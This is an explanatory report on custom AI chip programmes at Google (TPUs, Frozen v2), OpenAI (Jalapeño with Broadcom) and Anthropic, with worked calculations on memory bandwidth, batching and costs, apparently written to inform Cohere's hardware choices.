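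Google changed its mind in 2013, when it estimated that its data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising their speech. Doubling them with ordinary processors would have been very expensive, so Google asked its engineers for an inference chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money. It continued to buy GPUs for training.

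The team designed, verified, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and it entered service in 2015. They saved time partly by making the TPU a card that plugged into Google's existing servers and took its instructions from the server's main processor. They also left out many energy-saving features, so at a tenth of its full load the chip still drew 88 per cent of its full power.

### How a TPU works

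Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Reading a number from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so a chip saves energy by using each number many times after reading it. The first TPU did this with a systolic array, a 256 by 256 grid of small multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

A two-by-two grid of multipliers shows the method. In this example, the chip multiplies two inputs, (4, 7) and (1, 2), by a matrix of weights with 2 and 5 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. Each multiplier holds one weight. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. Each multiplier multiplies the incoming number by its weight, adds any total arriving from above, then passes the new total down and the input number to the right.

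| Step | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 5) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | | | |
| 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 8 + 7 × 3 = 29 | |
| 3 | | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 | 20 + 7 × 1 = 27 |
| 4 | | | | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 |

The totals leaving the bottom row are the answers, (29, 27) for the first input and (8, 7) for the second. The grid read eight numbers (four weights and four input values) to do eight multiplications. A processor that read both numbers for every multiplication would have needed 16 reads.

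The saving grows with the size of the grid and the number of inputs. Google ran one of its networks with 200 inputs at a time, so on the full grid each input number was used in 256 multiplications and each weight in 200. That made about 13.1 million multiplications from 117,000 reads, or 112 per read. The grid's 65,536 multipliers could each do one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations a second.

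In return, Google gave up much flexibility. The first TPU had only about a dozen instructions. It ran at full speed on 8-bit whole numbers but at a quarter of that speed on 16-bit ones, and it could not do the floating-point arithmetic that nearly all training used. It also lacked the circuits that ordinary processors use to handle unpredictable programs, such as those that guess which instruction will come next. These omissions left more room for multipliers and memory, and control circuits took up only 2 per cent of the chip.

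Even matrix multiplication runs inefficiently when the matrix doesn't divide evenly into the chip's grid. One of Google's networks used 600 by 600 matrices, which the chip's 256 by 256 grid had to process in nine blocks. Nine full blocks would hold 589,824 weights, but the matrix has only 360,000, so 39 per cent of the places would be empty. A 512 by 512 grid would have left even more places empty, and the engineers calculated that it would take 32 microseconds to process the matrix, against 18 for the grid they built.

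### What the 2017 paper measured

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google was using in the same data centres in 2015, an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They tested six of Google's own neural networks, which together represented 95 per cent of its inference demand. Two were perceptrons, which connect every number in one layer to every number in the next. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as sentences, and two were convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small patches of an image.

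| Type of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | TPU speed relative to the K80 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | 61% | 16.7 and 60 times |
| LSTMs | 29% | 8 times and equal |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 25.4 and 26.3 times |

The TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the K80 and 29.2 times as fast as the Haswell, on an average weighted by how much Google used each network. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. Google kept its prices secret, and the paper used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar, so the per-watt result is indirect evidence that the chip met its cost target.

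Some of the TPU's advantage came from Google's need for quick answers. One network had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which limited how many requests a chip could process together. The K80 reached only 37 per cent of its top speed under that limit, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. A company processing documents overnight would have seen a smaller gap.

The first TPU's memory was also too slow for its processor. The chip read its main memory at 34 gigabytes a second, against 160 for the K80, and averaged only 23 per cent of its peak speed. The engineers estimated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. Some people at Google had expected applications to send work in larger batches, which would have needed less memory traffic. This mistake mattered less because the K80 was so poorly suited to the job.

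A company starting now would find Nvidia's GPUs much harder to beat. Nvidia began adding matrix-multiplying circuits to its data-centre GPUs in 2017, and its current GPUs are built largely around AI. The models have changed too. None of the six networks was a transformer, and the largest had 100 million weights, about one two-thousandth as many as Command A+.

### The TPUs of 2026

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Both can do either job, but Google gave the 8t more arithmetic capacity and the 8i faster access to memory. The published figures come from *Our eighth generation TPUs*, by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure.

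| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Training | Inference |
| Published size or memory | 9,600 chips in one "superpod", sharing 2 petabytes of memory | 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory and 384 MB on the chip itself |
| Gain over Ironwood, the previous TPU | Nearly 3 times the computing power per pod | 80% more performance per dollar |
| Work per watt, compared with Ironwood | Up to 2 times | Up to 2 times |

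A superpod can do 121 exaflops, or 121 billion billion calculations a second. That is about 12.6 petaflops per chip, more than 130 times the peak of the first TPU, although the new figure is for 4-bit numbers and the old one for 8-bit. An 80 per cent gain in performance per dollar means the same work costs about 56 per cent of what it did before.

These gains are relative to Google's own previous chip, so they don't show what Google saves by not buying GPUs. Google has an advantage over Nvidia in scale, because its network can connect up to a million TPUs in one cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

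The 8i is an example of co-design. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, helped to plan it. The engineers chose the amount of on-chip memory to suit the KV cache of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Google had to predict this need, and Vahdat wrote that it had anticipated the growth in inference several years earlier. Google can adjust both its models and its chips, whereas Cohere shrinks its models to fit the chips it can buy.

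On 9 November Google announced two more versions, the TPU 8i Max and the TPU 8tx. They are due in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*). The 8i Max is for very long texts. The 8tx is for secure and confidential inference, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

### A chip shaped around Gemini

Google may also be planning a much more specialised chip, separate from its TPU line. On 20 July 2026 The Information reported, and Reuters and Bloomberg Law repeated, that Google was developing a server chip, informally called Frozen v2, for its Gemini models. According to *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026), part of Gemini's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and calculations, would be built permanently into the circuits. An earlier version would have had the weights built in as well, according to *Google reportedly developing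 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026). With Frozen v2, Google could still load new weights, so it could update Gemini as long as the architecture stayed the same.

The chip would reportedly produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Google's latest TPUs. Google hopes to do this by reducing calculations and data movement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026). The figure is a projection, since the chip doesn't exist yet and would be used in 2028 at the earliest. When the story came out, Google had not confirmed the project and was still deciding how much of the model to fix in the chip. No further news of it seems to have appeared since July.

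A shortage of computing power is part of Google's motive. Milwaukee Sun's *Google plans custom chip to run Gemini models faster* reports that the shortage had caused tension inside Google and led its cloud business to turn away some customers. If electricity limits a data centre's capacity, a chip that needs a sixth of the energy per token could serve six times as many requests. Cohere would gain less, because electricity is only a small part of its rent.

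Frozen v2 would also be a bet that Gemini's architecture will change little for several years. Cohere could not safely have made the same bet on its own models in 2025, because it switched to a mixture-of-experts design the next year with Command A+. A chip fixed to Command A's architecture would have been out of date before it reached volume production.

### Why the programme pays

Google can spread the cost of a design over a very large number of chips. If a generation cost $500 million to design, a figure chosen only for illustration, the design cost per chip would be about $52,000 across one superpod of 9,600 chips and about $520 across 100 superpods. Cohere's contracts with BUZZ HPC and Boost Run probably cover between 4,000 and 6,000 GPUs in total, well short of one superpod.

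Most of Google's TPU use comes from its own products. The Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Google also uses TPUs to train the models behind it. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) said in the spring that TPUs were mostly for Google's own use, with some use by Anthropic. Google pays for inference for its own products, so it keeps any savings from a better chip.

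Outside customers add to the volume. Google has long rented out TPUs through its cloud, and in 2026 it began selling them for use in customers' own data centres (Ghoshal, July 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by October Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, and that sales of complete systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of its cloud revenue.

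The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028 (정, 2026, *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*). This is a bold forecast, since Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the vast majority of it from other cloud services.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has given the most direct public evidence on profitability. At a conference in September, he said that Google's AI servers earn back their cost in less than two years on average, and that servers with Google's own chips, called TPUs, take half as long as those with GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). But Kurian sells TPUs, and his figures may leave out the cost of designing the chip, which a small buyer would struggle with most.

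Google has also spent more than ten years on the software. It made the first TPU work with TensorFlow, its existing tool for building neural networks, so that its developers could move programs over quickly. For its first 18 months in service, the TPU used all of its on-chip working memory, until engineers finished software that allocated the memory better and needed little more than half of it.

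Today's TPUs support JAX, on which Cohere built its training framework, and vLLM, which can run Command A+. Cohere would still have to tune and test its models on TPUs, but it could rent the chips, and its customers could buy them. TPUs are therefore a possible alternative to Nvidia's chips that Cohere wouldn't have to design.

### How much of the design others do

Google designs its TPUs with partners, but none of the companies appears to have published what share of the work each does. Broadcom, the longest-standing partner, helped design the 8t, while MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, reportedly leads the work on the 8i, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

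In April 2026, Broadcom signed a long-term agreement to develop and supply Google's future TPUs, and a second agreement to supply networking and other parts for Google's server racks. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) reported that the arrangement runs through 2031. In Broadcom's filing, that date seems to apply to the second agreement, so the chip agreement may have a different length.

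Google is nevertheless bringing in more partners. Marvell, another American chip company, agreed on 29 July to develop custom chips for it, according to DIGITIMES's *Google、Marvell長約先擋博通 聯發科短期影響相對有限* (2026). Several companies will share the work on the tenth-generation TPU, according to Liu's *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (2026). Splitting the work lets Google make its suppliers compete, which is possible only because its orders are big enough to attract several of them. Google still buys from Nvidia, and Vahdat said in April that Google would be among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers.

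## OpenAI: a first chip designed with Broadcom

Broadcom, Google's longest-standing TPU partner, also helped OpenAI design its first custom chip, Jalapeño, and supplied the networking. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it on 24 June 2026 as a chip for inference. OpenAI based the architecture on what it knew about its own models, kernels and future products. Celestica, which like Cohere is based in Toronto, worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

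OpenAI (2025) announced the partnership on 13 October 2025, saying it would design accelerators drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Broadcom was to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The two companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet normally sets out the main terms of a deal before a full contract, so the 10 gigawatts was more a plan than a firm order.

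Ten gigawatts is about 1,500 times the power that BUZZ HPC has secured at Merritt for the GPUs Cohere will use. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a system of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips, although later generations will probably draw different amounts. OpenAI has enough users to need chips on this scale. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the companies announced the deal, and OpenAI pays for the inference that produces their answers.

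### Why memory speed limits inference

A chip whose memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200, needs 12.5 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token. That limits a single request to 80 tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes much less time. At one byte each, 100 gigabytes holds 100 billion weights. The model does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, or 200 billion operations per token. A chip that can do 4,000 trillion operations a second needs 0.05 milliseconds to do them. Its multipliers would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time while the weights are read from memory.

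Serving many requests together uses those multipliers. The figures below assume that the chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

| Requests served together | Time to read the weights | Time to calculate | Tokens a second per request | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0.05 ms | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 12.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 80 | 800 |
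| 250 | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 80 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 12.5 ms | 25 ms | 40 | 20,000 |

Until a GPU is handling 250 requests at once, adding another barely slows the others. Beyond that, the multipliers are the bottleneck and every answer takes longer. At $3.63 an hour, the price per GPU in the BUZZ HPC contract, a million tokens would cost $12.60 with one request at a time and about 5 cents with 250.

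Real systems fall well short of this because the chip also has to read a separate KV cache for each request. If 50 requests have caches of 1 gigabyte each, the chip has to read 150 gigabytes for every round of tokens. That takes 18.75 milliseconds, so each request gets 53 tokens a second instead of 80.

When the model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so an 8,000-token prompt in this example needs about 400 milliseconds of arithmetic but only one 12.5-millisecond read of the weights. Engineers call this stage prefill and the writing stage decode. An inference chip needs fast multipliers for prefill and fast memory for decode.

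### What OpenAI changed in the design

The most direct improvement is faster memory. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and reads it at up to 15.4 terabytes a second, according to *Hot Chips 2026*, Tom's Hardware's coverage of OpenAI's August talk at a chip designers' conference. At that speed, the limit in the example would rise from 80 tokens a second to 154. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the amount to read and double the limit to 308. Jalapeño's multipliers are also about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

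A designer can also put more memory on the processor itself, as the American companies Groq and Cerebras have done (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*). OpenAI instead kept most of the data in HBM4 and tried to reduce the time lost retrieving it.

It did this by dividing the chip into 64 slices, each with its own processing core and a nearby portion of the memory. In a GPU, a request for data passes through a more complicated memory system, and the resulting delay matters most when there is little other work to do in the meantime. On Jalapeño, engineers can place weights and KV caches next to the core that will use them. A separate network on the chip combines the cores' results.

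Spreading a model over several chips also speeds up decode, because each chip reads only its own share of the weights. Tom's Hardware calculated that a rack of 128 Jalapeños could read a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, about half a terabyte, more than 2,000 times a second. But in OpenAI's fastest published test of a model that size, a single user got 694 tokens a second. The test may have used only part of a rack. Chips also have to exchange results and wait for each other, so adding memory speed alone brings smaller and smaller gains.

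The multipliers form a systolic array like the TPU's, but can work on smaller matrices. This avoids some of the waste Google had when it fitted a 600 by 600 matrix into a 256 by 256 grid. It also makes Jalapeño less dependent on the exact dimensions of a model.

OpenAI chose not to use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode because demand changes, although Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from such a split. Suppose an operator has 100 chips and assigns half to each stage, but the incoming work needs 70 chips for prefill and 30 for decode. The prefill group could handle only 71 per cent of the load, and about 29 of the decode chips would be idle. A single pool could keep all 100 chips working, but each chip would have to be reasonably good at both jobs.

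Sources disagree about how specialised the chip is. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that a chip optimised for a company's "particular" language models will outperform any GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip and reject the idea that it is tuned to OpenAI's models. The test results support them, because Jalapeño also did well on Chinese models that OpenAI had not planned to run on it. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from designing for language-model inference in general. A chipmaker could offer that to many customers, so Cohere would not need its own chip to benefit.

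### Nine months to tape-out

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and it believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. A chip this large commonly takes 18 months to two years to reach tape-out. In its June announcement, OpenAI also described the nine months as running "from design to production", but production starts well after tape-out.

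The starting point is also open to interpretation. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so nine months would put the initial design around February 2025. But they also say OpenAI began hiring the team and working on the design in mid-2024, about 16 months before tape-out. A company with no chip engineers would also have to hire a team, so 16 months is the better figure for Cohere.

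The later stages took longer. OpenAI had been testing finished chips for about three months by late August 2026, so they arrived roughly six months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of that year. On that schedule, OpenAI will have large volumes about three and a half years after its first hires. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU, a much simpler chip.

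OpenAI sped up the design with its own models, which explored different ways of building parts of the chip, shortened the cycle of testing and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this had brought "massive area reductions", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025). OpenAI later gave SemiAnalysis more modest figures, saying that AI-assisted design had made the matrix multipliers 10 per cent smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8 per cent smaller. Even these reductions are valuable on a chip already about as large as a foundry can print, because they leave room for more multipliers.

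It is hard to tell how much AI sped up the nine-month effort. OpenAI also had Broadcom's experience, plenty of money and a hardware chief, Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's TPUs. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without its models.

The evidence that AI helped with the software is stronger. Jalapeño's kernels are long, some about 3,000 lines. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that within two months, engineers using Codex, the company's coding agent, had three unplanned models running well. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the whole model would have gained less.

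If coding agents can do this for other companies, Nvidia's software advantage will be less of an obstacle to new chips. Shan and colleagues suggest that it may be gone. But TechInsights still lists Jalapeño's immature software as a weak point, and OpenAI said in August that it was still "maturing the software". Getting three models to run well in a laboratory is also easier than keeping a service reliable for millions of users.

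### What OpenAI has measured

In June, OpenAI said early tests pointed to performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". It gave no figures but promised a detailed technical report in the coming months. On 25 August it published its first measurements and presented the architecture at the Hot Chips conference. These provide most of what it had promised.

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, using three models with downloadable weights: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. It compared the chip with Nvidia's GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B and with the GB300 on the other two.

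| Model | Most tokens a second per kilowatt: Jalapeño | Nvidia | Fastest speed for one user, tokens a second: Jalapeño | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1,459 | 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 700 | 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 694 | 182 |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300, and its fastest speed for one user was 2.7 to 4.1 times as high. OpenAI also published much larger ratios, including one of 104 for DeepSeek R1, which compares the two chips at the GB300's fastest speed for a single user. The GB300 can serve hardly anyone else at that speed, so an operator with many users would not normally run it that way.

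The per-kilowatt figures depend on each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the figures by those ratings gives about 12,700 tokens a second for one Jalapeño on Kimi K2.5 and about 16,600 for one GB300. OpenAI's chip was therefore slower, but it is rated at half the power.

This suits OpenAI, whose growth is limited by the power available in data centres rather than by its budget, according to Shan and colleagues. If it can't get more electricity, it can serve more people only by getting more tokens from each watt. Electricity makes up little of Cohere's rent, so Cohere would care more about tokens per dollar.

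There is less evidence on tokens per dollar. Tan said Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, but Broadcom sells the chip, and Millward did not report which GPU Tan meant. Shan and colleagues estimated that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar. They attributed part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's profit margin, which is high but lower than Nvidia's.

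They consider Rubin the fairer comparison, since it also uses HBM4 and has started to reach customers. Jalapeño still did more work per megawatt than Rubin did in Nvidia's published July results, even though Rubin was using speculative decoding and Jalapeño wasn't. SemiAnalysis estimates that the technique cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, so adding it could improve Jalapeño's results a lot. But Rubin's software was also at an early stage, so its results should improve too.

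SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems matched those on Nvidia's chips. This rules out less accurate calculations as the only reason for Jalapeño's speed. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. AI agents work in many steps and keep returning to earlier text, which puts more strain on the KV cache, and SemiAnalysis had seen no results from its own benchmark for such work. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's lead is even wider on the company's own frontier models, but it has not published those figures.

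Even with these caveats, the results are unusually good for a first attempt. Shan and colleagues say first-generation chips are generally not competitive, and that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer without establishing successful programmes. Cohere could not assume its first chip would be as good as OpenAI's.

### From samples to deployment

All the August results came from the first version of the chip. A revised version was already at the foundry, and SemiAnalysis expects it to do about 25 per cent more work per watt.

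It is less clear how many chips OpenAI has. Tan said on 2 September that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño. A week earlier, Shan and colleagues had written that OpenAI had only engineering samples and would have nothing more for some time. Both could be right if Broadcom's first shipments were small. OpenAI planned to have a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that Jalapeño was processing customers' requests.

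The next target is 100 megawatts, according to Shan and colleagues. That would take about 80,000 chips, but it is only 1 per cent of the 10 gigawatts planned for the end of 2029. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help pay for the expansion. The two firms are to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Tan warned investors that memory shortages and delays in building data centres could prevent customers from installing chips as soon as Broadcom ships them.

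OpenAI has a second generation of the chip "deep in development" and is starting to plan a third. It will still buy from other companies, because Jalapeño can't train new models and OpenAI expects to need far more computing power than its own chip can provide. Ho told Axios that Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras would all be suppliers. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to give OpenAI more bargaining power with Nvidia, even though it doesn't replace Nvidia's GPUs.

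Cohere can't get OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, though it can rent Google's TPUs. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips itself that he could not imagine when it could sell any. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reported in late September that OpenAI had not ruled out wider use but expected to have its "hands full" for "a good long time".

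## Anthropic: from buying chips to designing them

OpenAI had been working on Jalapeño for almost two years when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began to consider designing its own chip. As of 10 April 2026, Anthropic was exploring the idea because AI chips were scarce, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026). It had not chosen a design, and one source said it had not formed a team. It could still decide only to buy chips.

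By early July, Anthropic had started early work on a custom chip and talked to Samsung about manufacturing it, according to three people with direct knowledge of the project cited in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Anthropic had not yet committed to a design (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*).

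Anthropic confirmed the project on 5 August. It said it was hiring engineers to co-design chips and models so that Claude would run faster and more efficiently, Reuters reported. It had already hired Clive Chan, who helped build OpenAI's chip programme, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Later that month it hired Amir Salek, who co-founded Google's TPU programme and ran it until 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). If Cohere designed its own chips, it would have to compete for engineers with Anthropic, which offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year in an August job listing to those who had already helped ship a chip (Anthropic, 2026).

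In another listing, *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, Anthropic said it had decided to "take design authority" over its hardware, meaning that it will make the main technical decisions. But it called the programme "partner-heavy" and expected to use outside companies for design services, ready-made circuit blocks, manufacturing, packaging and testing. This helps to explain the team's small size. *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), which summarised a report by The Information, said the team had only 15 people in November and was using Claude to speed up its engineering.

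### What Anthropic has not announced

Anthropic has not published a specification, named a foundry or given a date. OpenAI took about 16 months to go from its first hires to tape-out, and six more to get finished samples. At that pace, Anthropic would have its first chips around the middle of 2028.

The reports about Samsung have become more detailed, but neither company appears to have confirmed them. *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) cites a July report by the Korean outlet NewsWorks that Samsung had won the order. The claim rested partly on guesswork from the fact that Anthropic had named Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as infrastructure partners, and only Samsung also makes processors for other companies. But all three make memory, which Anthropic needs whoever manufactures its chip.

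In October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* described a first run of about 200,000 chips, designed by Broadcom and drawing 1,300 watts each. It gave the memory as either 192 or 288 gigabytes, so either the design was unfinished or the source didn't know. These figures are best treated as rumour.

### Matching a chip's memory to a model

Memory is one example of what Anthropic could gain from co-design. A chip already on sale may have slightly more or slightly less memory than a model needs, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explained, and a slight shortfall can be expensive.

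Suppose Anthropic is planning a model with 600 billion weights of 4 bits each, which take up 300 gigabytes. If it wants to serve 100 requests at once, each with a 1-gigabyte KV cache, it needs 400 gigabytes of memory in all.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Total memory | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU already on sale | 192 GB | 3 | 576 GB | 176 GB |
| Custom chip sized for the model | 216 GB | 2 | 432 GB | 32 GB |

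Two of the GPUs would fall 16 gigabytes short, so Anthropic would have to use a third. With 12.5 per cent more memory on each chip, two would be enough. The real saving would be smaller, because the custom chip's extra memory costs money and Anthropic could use the three GPUs' spare memory to serve more requests when demand was high.

Anthropic could also change the model, as Cohere does. With 560 billion weights instead of 600 billion, the model would need 380 gigabytes and fit on two of the GPUs. A company that controls both the chip and the model can choose whichever change is cheaper or does less harm to quality.

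Anthropic has to choose the memory size years before the chip is ready. If its researchers later needed 700 billion weights, the total would rise to 450 gigabytes, which is more than a pair of the custom chips could hold. To reduce this risk, Anthropic wants its chip engineers to work directly with the teams that write its kernels and run its inference. The engineers and those teams also have to agree on number formats.

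### How engineers check a chip, and where Claude could help

Verification is a promising place to use AI because much of the work is writing code and finding out why it failed. Engineers usually start with simulation, but they can't try every input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Engineers therefore choose cases that seem likely to expose faults and keep track of which parts of the design they have tested.

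They may then load the design onto an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits they can rearrange to imitate another chip. The FPGA runs much faster than a simulation, so they can try real software on the design before they pay a foundry to make the chip.

With formal verification, engineers can cover every case without running each one. They write a rule, such as "two cores must never write to the same memory location at once". A program turns the circuit and the rule into a logical formula, then tries to find inputs that break the rule or prove that none exist. The search can take impossibly long on a large circuit, so engineers use the method mainly on smaller blocks. One task in Anthropic's August listing was to decide "where formal earns its keep versus simulation".

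Claude could write tests and rules, sort hundreds of failures by likely cause and suggest corrections. Anthropic is also training it for this work. In July, Anthropic advertised for an engineer to create chip-design exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score (*Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)*, 2026). The exercises were to cover writing circuit descriptions, verifying them and laying out the circuits. Verification suits this training well because a program can often score the answer.

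People still have to check the rules, because if Claude wrote one that was too weak, a faulty circuit could pass with a correct proof.

The time Claude could save is easy to overestimate. Suppose a team needs 18 months to reach tape-out, spending the last eight mostly on finding and fixing faults, and then waits six months for samples. If Claude cut the eight months before tape-out to four, the whole project would take 20 months instead of 24, a saving of about 17 per cent. Claude could save more time by catching a fault that would otherwise force the foundry to make the chip again.

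Anthropic's engineers reportedly estimate that Claude could make chip design faster than it is at Nvidia and AMD. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026), they compared their own work with estimates of how those companies operate and did not measure equivalent projects. Anthropic also had an incentive to be optimistic, since it was preparing to go public and was promoting Claude's chip-design skills to investors, according to The Information's headline, *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

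### Why Anthropic keeps buying

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In its April announcement of a new TPU deal, Anthropic (2026) said this mix lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. Having several suppliers also strengthens its position in negotiations, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out. But it takes extra engineering, because each kind of chip has its own software, "failure modes, and operational quirks", as Anthropic wrote in a job listing. If Anthropic designed its own chip, its engineers would have to support that one too.

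Anthropic has signed very large contracts with these and other suppliers. It said only that the April deal with Google and Broadcom was for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs. InterCapital, an investment firm, gave the figure of about 3.5 gigawatts and also described the SpaceX contract. The Amazon terms come from Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), the Microsoft figure from AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the AMD terms from Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*.

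| Supplier | Hardware | Size or value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts, for more than $100 billion | Ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 gigawatts | Starting in 2027 |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 gigawatts | Starting in 2027 |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud | $30 billion | Announced November 2025 |
| SpaceX | Colossus data centres | $1.25 billion a month | Until May 2029 |

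The TPU deal alone is for more than 500 times the power that BUZZ HPC has secured for Cohere's GPUs at Merritt, and the table is far from complete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments and expected another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. The figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of the document that a company files with the US financial regulator before offering shares to the public.

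A custom chip can't replace much of this capacity soon. If the October rumour is right, the first 200,000 chips would draw 260 megawatts before cooling, or about 2.5 per cent of the 10.5 gigawatts that Amazon, Google and AMD may supply. Much of that capacity is due to start arriving before Anthropic is likely to have samples of its own chip. The SpaceX contract is the easiest to replace, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

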